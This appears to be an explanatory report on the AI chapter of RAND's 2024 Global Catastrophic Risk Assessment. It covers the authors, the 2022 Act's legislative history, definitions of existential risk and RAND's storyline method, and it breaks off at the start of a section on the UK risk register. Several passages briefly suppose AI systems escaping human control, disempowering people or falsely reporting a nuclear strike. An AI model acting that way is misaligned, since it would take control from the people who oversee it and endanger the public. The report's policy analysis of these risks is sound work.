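# Artificial intelligence in RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

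## What is the assessment, and who wrote it?

In October 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a long study of six dangers that could do lasting damage to human civilization: artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND produced it in response to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the US government to assess such risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave each danger a chapter and asked much the same questions about all six: what causes the risk, how likely and how bad it is, whether it will change over the next decade, and what anyone can do about it.

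AI has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid or a bomb, and Willis and colleagues treated it mainly as an amplifier of other risks. It could make nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage more likely or worse, and it could destabilize economies, governments and infrastructure. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, a technical term meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling. They saw "no compelling evidence" that highly capable AI could take over and people lose control in the next 30 years, the period the assessment covers. They still expected the risks from AI to grow over the coming decade, and they listed a pause in AI development among the possible countermeasures.

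The assessment has 19 named authors and is 236 pages long. Sixteen of those pages are about AI, roughly as many as are about supervolcanoes. It is a literature review, for which the team searched databases of scholarly papers, preprints and reports by keyword and read only unclassified, nonsensitive work. The AI chapter was therefore limited by the quality of the research that was public at the time, and it did not draw on any classified intelligence about AI.

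### Who asked for it, and whose view it is

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster agency within the Department of Homeland Security, to coordinate the assessment jointly and to work with senior officials from many other agencies. FEMA and the department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which RAND operates, to do the analysis. The directorate sponsored the work.

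HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center, which means that a federal department sponsors it under a long contract, and an outside organization runs it and employs the researchers. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up such centers to get independent analysis. The department chose RAND to run HSOAC in 2016, under a five-year contract that RAND (2016) valued at up to $494.7 million. HSOAC replaced an earlier center, the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute. Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland Security FFRDC* reported that the department later decided to keep RAND in charge. The contract number printed in the assessment belongs to RAND's second contract. HigherGov (2022), a database of government contracts, lists that contract at $495 million and links to the department's justification for awarding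 it without full and open competition.

Most of HSOAC's work is more routine than assessing global catastrophic risk. RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* lists nine lines of work, including purchasing, personnel policy and disaster preparedness. The assessment was one task order within that work.

RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* (2024) describes the center's analyses as nonpartisan, independent and objective, as one would expect from a contractor. RAND and the department must both agree to each project, and RAND has an obvious interest in keeping the contract. It is unclear which way that interest would bias a chapter on AI. The department might prefer the threat to look large, because large threats bring budgets, or small, because it would then have less to do.

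The authors state that their results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security). This wording is standard, and nearly the same sentence appears in RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024), so it is no sign that the department disliked the findings. It does make clear that the findings are the authors' own, which readers have tended to overlook. Two weeks after the release, Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that the department had published the assessment, and Pielke's subtitle called it "a new U.S. government assessment." RAND published it. Congress had required an assessment and the government commissioned the study, but the judgments in it are the authors' and are not binding. The authors present them as material for FEMA's own response to the Act.

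### The authors and their advisers

Henry H. Willis and Anu Narayanan led the project, and small teams assessed the individual hazards. Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote the AI chapter.

Kalra has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University. According to her staff profile, RAND's *Nidhi Kalra*, she started RAND's policy work on autonomous vehicles, testified about them at three congressional hearings, and codirected a RAND center on decisionmaking under uncertainty. Much of her research now concerns climate change. Lathrop is an associate engineer with a doctorate in mechanical engineering, and RAND (2026) lists her fields as AI risk, autonomous systems and emerging technologies. Her later publications on AI, listed on RAND's *Emily Lathrop* page, include *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, both from 2025.

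These backgrounds probably influenced the chapter. Its verdict about likelihood depends on the idea of deep uncertainty, which is Kalra's specialty. It is also the specialty of Robert Lempert, another of the 19, who coauthored the book that the chapter uses to define the term. People trained in that school distrust single probabilities for unprecedented events, and they would likely have distrusted them here whatever the AI literature had contained. The chapter's discussion of nuclear war draws repeatedly on earlier work about AI and nuclear strategy by Edward Geist, who cowrote the nuclear chapter.

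In the acknowledgments, Willis and colleagues thank Jason Matheny, RAND's president; Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who was also serving at the Department of Homeland Security; and several officials for advice on how to analyze and manage global and emerging risks. Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, helped put the team in touch with other scholars of catastrophic risk. Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff commented as peer reviewers. Willis and colleagues say that none of these people is responsible for the findings, so the AI chapter doesn't necessarily represent Matheny's or Sunstein's views.

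### What counts as AI

Willis and colleagues define AI as computer systems that can perform tasks at or near the human level, such as recognizing speech, solving problems, making decisions and learning. The AI chapter adds a broader definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. That would include both a program that scores prisoners for parole and a superintelligence. The authors concede that this variety makes it hard to generalize about the risks.

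The AI chapter of RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment separates narrow AI, which works in a single cognitive domain such as image classification, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. It classifies all existing systems as narrow. This was already an awkward fit in 2024, because the same chapter describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as general in purpose and adaptable to many tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them. Whether or not such models come close to AGI, they are not narrow in the way that an image classifier is, so neither category suits them.

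### Catastrophe and extinction

Congress set the assessment's scope by defining two terms in the Act. It defined global catastrophic risk as the danger of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." It defined the narrower term, existential risk, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction."

The first definition doesn't specify how much harm is significant. Willis and colleagues considered a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, from a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster risk office. Taken literally, this threshold is too broad, because it would include cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million, though civilization continues despite both. It also leaves out harms other than deaths and financial losses,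 and seems intended for sudden events. They kept it as one measure among others and read the Act's term as covering slow harm too. Their example is AI, which might spread through critical infrastructure and lead to the collapse of civilization through a long accumulation of smaller harms, whereas an asteroid might bring catastrophe quickly.

Many philosophers define existential risk more broadly. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to start academic research on the subject, includes any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and one of his examples is a world locked under an oppressive totalitarian regime. Billions of people may be alive in that world, but they have permanently lost the chance of anything better.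 The UN disaster risk office also counts an "irreversible end of development" as existential.

The choice between these definitions matters a great deal for AI. Suppose that AI systems came to hold all the real power, and that people lived on with no say in what happened and no way to regain control. This would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and his own examples include a "badly programmed" superintelligence. It would not be one under the Act, because humanity would not be extinct. It would presumably still be a global catastrophe, since losing the ability to govern itself is a setback for a civilization by any ordinary standard, but the Act has no test for what counts as a setback.

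| Outcome | Existential under the Act? | Existential for Bostrom and Ord? | Global catastrophe under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People survive, but AI systems hold power for good | No | Yes | Presumably |
| Civilization collapses and the survivors never rebuild it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds of millions die, and civilization recovers | No | No | Yes |

The Act therefore still covers disempowerment, but not in its top category. An official who ranks threats by the Act's terms could reasonably place disempowerment below any threat that might kill everyone.

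Willis and colleagues recognize that extinction is hard to define. They note that some researchers consider humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, while others ask whether people who had lost their free will to a powerful manipulative force would still be humanity in the sense that matters. Willis and colleagues leave these questions open and instead consider four kinds of harm: mortality, ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability. Disempowerment can fall under reduced human capability, and their summary lists it among the most significant consequences of AI.

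The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment also does not keep strictly to the Act's wording. A passage on ancient myths of destruction says existential risk involves a "permanent, unrecoverable end of human potential," which is Bostrom's idea, not the one Congress enacted. As a result, "existential" can mean either extinction or something wider, depending on the passage.

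## What did Congress ask for, and did the law name AI?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires federal officials to assess catastrophic risks every ten years, plan how to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe, and hold an exercise to test the plan. The Act does not mention AI, but its list of example threats ends with "emerging technologies." Its sponsors mentioned AI only in press releases and a committee report. The assessment covers six dangers and has a chapter on AI because the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA and RAND interpreted "emerging technologies" to include it.

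### From a Senate bill to the defense law

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, on June 23, 2022. They were the two most senior members of the committee that would consider it. The first text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was numbered S. 4488. Five weeks later Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8574, with Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat. Congress Docket (2022), a bill-tracking site, lists no action on the House bill after its referral to two committees and a subcommittee.

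The Senate bill got a little further. On August 3, Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute, which is a new text for the whole bill, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved it by voice vote. The committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), explained the substitute section by section and included a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. The budget office expected almost no effect on mandatory spending or revenue. It did not estimate what agencies would spend to do the work, and the final Act authorizes no money for it.

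The committee filed that report on December 13, and the bill then went onto the Senate calendar, according to LegiScan (2022), a database of legislation. It never got a floor vote. In October, Peters and Portman had already submitted a new version, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2022), as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. A further revision became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the defense act, Public Law 117-263.

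The committee report therefore explains a bill that Congress did not pass. It describes a presidential committee that the final law does not create. Anyone using the report to interpret the Act has to check each point against the enacted text.

Who first suggested the bill to Portman is unclear, but several people argued for it in public. *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (Carson and Rogers, 2022) made the case to defense readers. Both were former members of Congress; Brad Carson had also been Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They argued that the health department prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department worked on arms control, each with its own priorities, but nobody had assessed the dangers together. On AI, they quoted the National Intelligence Council's *Global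 Trends 2040*, a long-range forecast for the US intelligence agencies, which listed "runaway AI" as an existential threat alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

On the day of the committee vote, Kaushik (2022) supported the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, published on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization. Kaushik's main worry about AI was misuse. Dictators might use machine learning to extend their power, and an algorithm that finds cures for drug-resistant infections might help a bioterrorist find viruses that evade those cures. Kaushik also pointed out how quickly an emerging technology can become an existential threat. In 1939, Einstein warned Roosevelt about a nuclear chain reaction, and 23 years later nuclear weapons had almost destroyed humanity.

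Organized philanthropy appears in the record later. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic group, granted $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, an advocacy organization. In September 2024, Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND discussed how to implement the Act. The summit took place a month before RAND published the assessment and almost two years after the Act passed, so it is weak evidence about who got the law passed in 2022.

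### What the bill lost and gained

| | Bill introduced in June 2022 | Act of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA |
| National intelligence leadership | On the committee | Not among the listed partners |
| Period for risk estimates | 30 years | 30 years |
| Period for forecasting whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 10 years |
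| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes | No |
| Repeat assessments | No | Every 10 years |
| Deadline for the civilian strategy | 1 year | None |
| Publication | Unclassified assessment, public strategy | No rule |

Portman and Peters originally wanted to put the President in charge. Within 90 days of enactment, the President was to set up a committee of senior officials, chaired jointly by a presidential representative and a deputy administrator of FEMA. Their October amendment dropped the committee and told the Secretary of Homeland Security to "conduct" the assessment. The final text only requires the Secretary and the head of FEMA to "coordinate" it. The published amendment gives no reason for moving the work out of the White House. The move put a disaster-response agency and its parent department in charge of a subject that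 includes nuclear strategy and AI, without the authority over other departments that a White House committee would have had. Because they only had to coordinate the assessment, it was also natural to hand the analysis to an outside contractor.

The loss of the intelligence provisions probably matters most for AI. The June bill put the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council on the committee and required a review of how well intelligence collection and early warning worked for particular threats. The October amendment kept the review but left out the officials, and the final law has neither. This is odd because the Senate committee and Carson and Rogers had both cited the council on technological threats. Congress did not forbid the department to consult intelligence agencies, and the law still lists the FBI and the national security adviser as partners. But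 the law did not require anyone to find out what the government secretly knew about AI development abroad, and RAND's team worked only from unclassified literature.

Congress also dropped a report on whether the government's own survival plans would work in each kind of catastrophe. Carson and Rogers, who supported the bill, called such plans the "last line of defense" and treated reviewing them as one of the bill's two critical steps.

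The assessment looks ahead 30 years for some conclusions and ten for others because Congress kept the 30-year period for estimating risk but shortened the period for predicting its direction. The finding that AI risks will probably grow over the coming decade responds to the requirement to predict direction. The finding about AI takeover uses the 30-year period.

One change in the definitions makes it easier for AI to qualify as a catastrophic threat. In the June bill, such a threat had to be capable of significantly harming civilization worldwide, destroying it, or leading to extinction. The final definition also covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure." An AI-assisted cyberattack that brought down power grids could meet that standard without coming close to ending civilization.

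The clearest gain is the ten-year renewal, which the August substitute added. Without it, the government could have written one report and stopped. The final Act also improves the rule on consulting experts in one respect. The June bill required the President to consult experts on catastrophic risk in general, whereas the Act requires the Secretary to consult experts on each listed kind of threat, including emerging technologies. However, the Act drops the June bill's provision that some of the experts should come from universities, companies and other nongovernmental institutions. This omission matters for AI because private companies build the most advanced systems.

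### What the Act requires

The Act's operative provisions are sections 7303 to 7308 of the public law. Some are now sections of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, but three appear there only as notes under another section. These notes are easy to miss, but they are still law.

Section 7303 requires coordination of the assessment, and section 7304 requires a report on it. The Secretary must send the report to the Senate committees on homeland security and armed services and the House committees on transportation and armed services, none of which is a science committee. The first report was due by December 23, 2023, and later ones are due every ten years, with the next due in December 2033. RAND published the assessment ten months after the first deadline. A 2026 release of the U.S. Code still has the same deadline and ten-year cycle.

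Section 7304 is also where Congress specified the contents:

- expert estimates of the combined catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- technical assessments, with explanations for lay readers
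- the factors that limit the assessment, and how research, money or new powers could overcome them
- a forecast of whether and why the risk will rise or fall significantly over ten years
- proposals for better assessment in future, and for legislation where appropriate.

The qualification in the second item matters for AI because it allows the government to give no probability for an individual threat if no credible one is available. The first item has no such qualification, so read strictly, it requires an estimate of the total risk even if some individual risks can't be estimated. This is an awkward demand, because a total that includes AI can hardly be more reliable than the estimate for AI.

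RAND took on a narrower task than the Act set out. Willis and colleagues list the activities from the Act that they undertook, including estimates for each assessed threat "where reasonably feasible and credible," but not an estimate of the combined risk. They also replaced the comprehensive list of threats with scenarios for the six they had chosen. The assessment alone therefore does not contain everything Congress ordered. This does not put RAND in breach, because the legal duty belongs to the Secretary, who could have filled the gaps in the department's own report.

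The remaining duties concern what happens after a catastrophe. Section 7305 requires the Secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that describe how federal agencies work together in emergencies. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, which Congress defined as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The planners must assume that several levels of infrastructure are down, state and local governments are barely working, and the military is occupied by a conflict or otherwise unable to help much.

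This is civil defense planning. It would help if an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity and water across the country, but it would do little about a gradual loss of control to AI systems, during which those services might keep running.

Section 7306 then requires FEMA to lead a national exercise, within a year after the annex is added, to test the strategy. Section 7307 requires recommendations to Congress on readiness and any new powers agencies might need, but sets no deadline. Section 7308 requires a report to Congress, within a year after the exercise, on the strategy's development and the exercise's findings.

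The deadlines have a serious weakness. As the U.S. Code shows, section 7305 sets no date for the annex, but the deadline for the exercise is counted from when the annex is finished, and the deadline for the final report is counted from the exercise. A department that never wrote the annex would never miss the later deadlines. The June bill had avoided this problem by requiring the strategy within a year and a plan to implement it 90 days later.

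Section 7309 gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. Nothing in the Act allows the department to regulate AI companies, demand information from them or stop a dangerous project.

### The "emerging technologies" clause

The definitions in section 7302 list six example threats. Five are specific: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and abrupt climate change. The sixth, as worded in the U.S. Code, is "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies." Congress used the same phrase in section 7304, in the rule on consulting experts. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear anywhere in the Act.

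They were not in the earlier Senate versions either. The phrase is identical in the June bill, the August substitute and the October amendment. So nobody removed AI from any published Senate text during the negotiations.

Willis and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Act names AI. Their introduction lists AI as one of six threats "identified in the GCRMA," their abbreviation for the Act. A footnote to that entry correctly gives the statutory phrase instead and explains that the assessment "focuses on the development of AI and advances in synthetic biology." Their preface suggests that RAND did not choose this focus alone, since it says the department and FEMA requested an assessment focused on the six subjects, including AI.

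Because of this choice, the assessment treated AI as a threat in its own right, in place of emerging technologies, and covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. It had no chapter on nanotechnology weapons, which the National Intelligence Council had named alongside runaway AI.

Reading the phrase to include AI was still sensible, because AI was an emerging technology in 2022 in the ordinary sense, and the phrase is broad enough to cover most of the ways it could go wrong. "Intentional" covers people who use AI to attack others, while "accidental" covers systems that fail and presumably those that pursue goals their developers never meant to give them. Because Congress mentioned development as well as use, a threat could count even if it arose in a laboratory before anyone released a product.

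The published texts do not explain why the drafters used a general category instead of naming AI in their list of threats to civilization. Congress did name AI where it wanted agencies to adopt the technology. The October amendment that carried the catastrophic risk provisions also contained an Advancing American AI Act, with principles for the government's use of AI, inventories of where agencies used it, and a program of rapid pilot projects. Both measures ended up in the same defense law. The drafters may have chosen a general category for the threats because the law was meant to produce reports for decades, and nobody in 2022 could know which technology would look most dangerous in 2033.

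### What the sponsors said about AI

The sponsors were more specific outside the text of the law. Peters's announcement of the bill, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, said it would help counter the risk of AI and other emerging technologies "being abused" in potentially catastrophic ways. The committee's report also called the abuse of technological advances such as AI a potential emerging risk, an idea it took from a 2021 publication by the Global Challenges Foundation, which studies catastrophic risks.

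The two senators seem to have been concerned about AI systems that escape human control, as well as abuse by people such as terrorists or hostile governments. In the Senate committee's announcement after its vote, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, they kept the language about abuse but added "AI systems gone awry" to the events for which the government was unprepared. Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence."

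"Gone awry" suggests an accident, which fits the statutory wording better than abuse alone. "Runaway uses" is more ambiguous. It might mean machines that people can no longer stop, or just a technology that people adopt faster than anyone can manage it. These are single phrases in press releases that also discuss disease, volcanoes and solar flares, so they are limited evidence. They show that the sponsors were thinking about AI and were concerned about more than deliberate misuse, but not that Congress as a whole had considered loss of control. Most members voted on the provisions as a small part of an enormous defense bill.

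### Accounts that need correcting

Some later accounts attributed the sponsors' example to the law itself. Pielke wrote that Congress had requested an assessment focused on six areas of risk, with AI first among them, and the same passage appears on a website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Those six areas are RAND's list, which differs from Congress's on AI. Congress also offered its six categories as examples and asked for a comprehensive list of threats, so "focused on six areas" is too narrow a description of its request.

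Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organization that works on catastrophic risk in Spanish-speaking countries, was more accurate. Its English summary of the Act gives the category correctly and adds AI and engineered pandemics in parentheses as examples. A reader could still mistake the examples for part of the law. One commenter asked whether the legislation explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence, and the reply confirmed that it did not.

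The next report must deal with emerging technologies, and the Secretary must consult experts on them, but no provision requires a chapter on AI. A future secretary who wanted to play down AI could concentrate on biotechnology and still claim to have followed the wording. By 2033 someone might even argue that AI, which already has more than a billion users, is no longer an emerging technology. That would be a poor argument given what Portman and Peters said in 2022, but Congress could have ruled it out by adding "artificial intelligence" to the list.

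## How did RAND assess six such different hazards?

The Act calls for an assessment of the likelihood and consequences of hazards that have very little in common. Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard and compared the answers mostly in words. They gave probabilities only where they thought the evidence was good enough, as for asteroids and supervolcanoes. They gave none of their own for AI, partly because of their judgment about AI and partly because their method didn't require probabilities.

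### The common questions

Each hazard chapter in RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment begins by tracing "pathways," the possible courses of events through which natural and human processes could lead to a global catastrophe. The chapter also covers likelihood, severity, trends, countermeasures, when the harm might come, what is uncertain and how good the evidence is. Each chapter has an overview table with mostly the same rows, so readers can compare hazards. Under likelihood, the entry for supervolcanoes is an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, or about one supereruption every 15,000 years, while the entry for AI is "deeply uncertain."

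To assess what people could do about each hazard, Willis and colleagues adapted a scheme that the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan published in 1981. People can try to make a hazard less likely, interrupt the process that turns it into harm, make the harm less severe, or recover better afterward. Their example is a severe solar storm, for which people could rely less on electricity, install controls that shut down the grid on a warning, keep spare high-voltage transformers, and stockpile food to last until engineers repair the damage. These measures depend on knowing how a solar storm would hurt people. Kalra and Lathrop, who wrote the AI chapter, had no such detailed account for AI. They marked recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

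The team also drew on the International Risk Governance Council's framework, which separates estimating a risk from judging whether society should tolerate it. Willis and colleagues mainly estimated the risks and left that judgment to later work, so the assessment contains no verdict on whether the risk from AI is acceptable.

### Four kinds of harm

Each of the assessment's four categories of harm has its own scale.

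| Category | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Damage to the natural systems people depend on | Minor degradation; significant degradation; shift to a different equilibrium; destruction |
| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Economic losses and governance failures of varying size |
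| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, bodily integrity, ties to other people or control over one's surroundings | Minor loss; significant loss; complete loss |

For the last three, RAND also considers how far the harm extends, from a region to the whole globe, and how long it lasts, from months to centuries.

RAND counted more than deaths because a hazard could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. It also drew on research showing that people don't judge risks by death tolls alone, and that very large tolls tend to numb them. The assessment quotes Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Nobel laureate, who said he would risk his life for one person but could not "multiply individual suffering by a hundred million."

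Assessing more than deaths is essential for AI, because a death count would miss disempowerment. But the scales become vaguer toward the bottom of the table, where many of the suggested harms from AI belong. Societal instability has no defined steps. Willis and colleagues call human capability, an idea they took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the hardest category to define. They chose not to measure it precisely so that it could accommodate different theories of what a good human life requires. The AI chapter also does not place AI on the mortality scale, although that scale requires only a rough order of magnitude.

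RAND limited its assessments to direct effects, while accepting that indirect effects matter too. This works for an asteroid, because the blast is plainly a direct effect and a war over food ten years later is not. It doesn't really work for AI, which RAND thinks does its damage mainly by making other hazards worse. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus, the deaths could count as a direct effect of the virus and an indirect effect of AI. The AI chapter still discusses this kind of case at length, so in practice RAND applied the rule more loosely to AI than to asteroids. The same scenario also appears in the pandemic chapter, so anyone adding up the six risks would have to avoid counting it twice.

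### Future people and present harms

The breadth of these categories also reflects a disagreement in ethics. Willis and colleagues describe utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most overall well-being, as the simplest case for giving priority to preventing extinction. Under assumptions they take from the philosopher William MacAskill, about 80 trillion people could live in the future, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. Nick Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

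Against this, the political scientist Joseph Nye warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one." Other critics doubt that people can feel moral concern for trillions of strangers who may never exist. Moral theories based on social contracts or virtue might instead favor people alive now, especially the vulnerable and those to whom we have special responsibilities. The usual reply is that such views are parochial. They also tend to offer less guidance on which policy to choose, because they don't typically involve calculating expected benefits.

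A similar dispute exists over AI. Willis and colleagues quote several critics who say that talk of doom draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that policymakers could in theory address both, but have limited attention, money and political capital. An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023 compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face-analysis software, wrote that existing harmful systems are more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real."

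Instead of choosing a side, the authors wanted what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views support the same policy for their own reasons. Their example is helping communities become more resilient, which would be useful in both ordinary disasters and a catastrophe. Testing AI systems before release might be another, since it could reveal racial bias as well as an ability to help build weapons.

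This compromise works as long as one measure serves both purposes. It doesn't help an official who has money for only one of two programs, which is the situation the critics have in mind. Researchers could examine budgets, laws and staff to find out whether concern about extinction takes resources from work on present harms. Willis and colleagues advise policymakers to consider that possibility, but they cite opinions about it rather than measurements.

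### Confidence and net risk

The method chapter diagrams what might follow a hazard. The result could be an event short of catastrophe, a catastrophe, the collapse of civilization, or extinction, and humanity might or might not recover. Willis and colleagues rate how well anyone understands each step. They have high confidence that people can recover from events short of catastrophe and that extinction is permanent, both of which are close to true by definition. They have medium confidence in what is known about how societies recover from catastrophes, because history has some examples. They have low confidence in what is known about every other step, including how a hazard might lead to collapse or extinction.

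According to a footnote, low confidence means that the best current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. This distinction matters in the AI chapter because it is easy to mistake little evidence that something will happen for evidence that it probably won't. Kalra and Lathrop did not rate their own claims about AI as high, medium or low confidence, so readers have to judge for themselves which are well supported.

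Net risk also matters more for AI than for most of the other hazards. Willis and colleagues define it as the risk left over after accounting for the benefits of whatever causes it and any efforts to reduce it. An asteroid has no benefits to subtract, but AI might help to design vaccines, spot asteroids and find ways to limit climate change.

The definition doesn't distinguish benefits that reduce catastrophic risk from benefits that only make the risk more worth taking. If AI speeds up vaccine development, it makes a catastrophic pandemic less likely, and one can sensibly weigh that against the help it gives to bioterrorists. Greater wealth from AI may be a good reason to accept some danger, but it doesn't reduce the danger. The AI chapter mentions both kinds of benefit but doesn't estimate AI's net effect on risk, so it can't establish whether AI will reduce the other five risks by more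 than it adds to them.

### Why probabilities were not central

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by its consequences and rank hazards by the result. Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not making this method the core of their assessment. One is that there is too little evidence. AI is entirely new as a source of catastrophe, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and extreme climate change depends on poorly understood processes. Analysts can sometimes fill such gaps with structured elicitation, a formal way to collect and combine expert judgments, but Willis and colleagues expected it to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They would have low confidence in such estimates "from any source for the foreseeable future."

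Their other reason is that the hazards come from very different processes. They wrote that comparing all six mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal." Supervolcanoes and asteroids are natural and rare. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war involve human activities that have gone on for decades or centuries and are now changing. AI is in its own group because it is a new human activity that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

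The argument from thin evidence is strong for AI. The argument from different processes is less convincing, because comparing unlike things is one of the main uses of probability. The comparison is misleading because some of the numbers rest on rock samples and others on guesswork, but an analyst can show that difference by giving a range. Willis and colleagues did so for nuclear war, reporting estimates for this century from negligible to more than 80 percent. A range that wide is not much use for planning, but it shows how little the experts agree.

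Jason Matheny, RAND's president when the assessment appeared, argued in a 2007 article cited by Willis and colleagues that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if its probability is very low. This argument depends on numbers, because expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. An analyst might call both risks deeply uncertain, but they would justify very different budgets. Officials who refuse to estimate the probability still have to decide how much to spend, and their decision implies some view about it.

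Others doubt that ordinary probability can represent ignorance. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes growing support among engineers, though some disagree, for the view that probability theory is the right tool for random variation but that a lack of knowledge may need another method, so that the two aren't confused. For example, a probability of 5 percent could come from thousands of observations or from a hunch, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

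The AI chapter leaves out numbers but still judges likelihood in words. On nuclear war, for example, Kalra and Lathrop call an AI system causing an unintended detonation the "least likely scenario" and AI contributing to accidental escalation "much likelier." These judgments are reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether "much likelier" means three times or three hundred times, and nobody will be able to check it later.

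### Storylines instead

Willis and colleagues used what some climate scientists call storylines instead of ranking the hazards. A storyline explains step by step how an event could lead to harm, without giving a probability for the whole sequence. In one from the AI chapter, a system that advises military leaders wrongly reports an enemy nuclear strike, and a leader who believes the report orders retaliation.

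RAND sees several advantages in this approach. People find events easier to grasp than percentages. Analysts can see which links in the chain of events they understand, and planners can look for places to break it. In the nuclear example, a government could improve the system, require independent confirmation of an attack, or give the leader more time, all without knowing the odds of a false report. Planners can also test a proposed policy against many storylines and change it where it fails.

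RAND treated each hazard as a case study and asked the same questions about every case, a method it took from the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, had worked toward a more ambitious assessment that would join several lines of research into one analysis. RAND's approach keeps the hazards mostly separate and leaves their interactions to the final chapter. This structure is awkward for AI, which matters in this assessment chiefly because of its interactions.

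Storylines are useful for finding precautions, but they are a poor way to decide how worried to be. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, so a frightening story may describe something that will almost certainly never happen. Analysts may also conclude that a danger is small just because they can't think of a convincing story about it.

### How the United Kingdom scores its risks

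The UK government assigns numbers to many of the dangers it plans for. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14, 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks in the register and explains the scoring.

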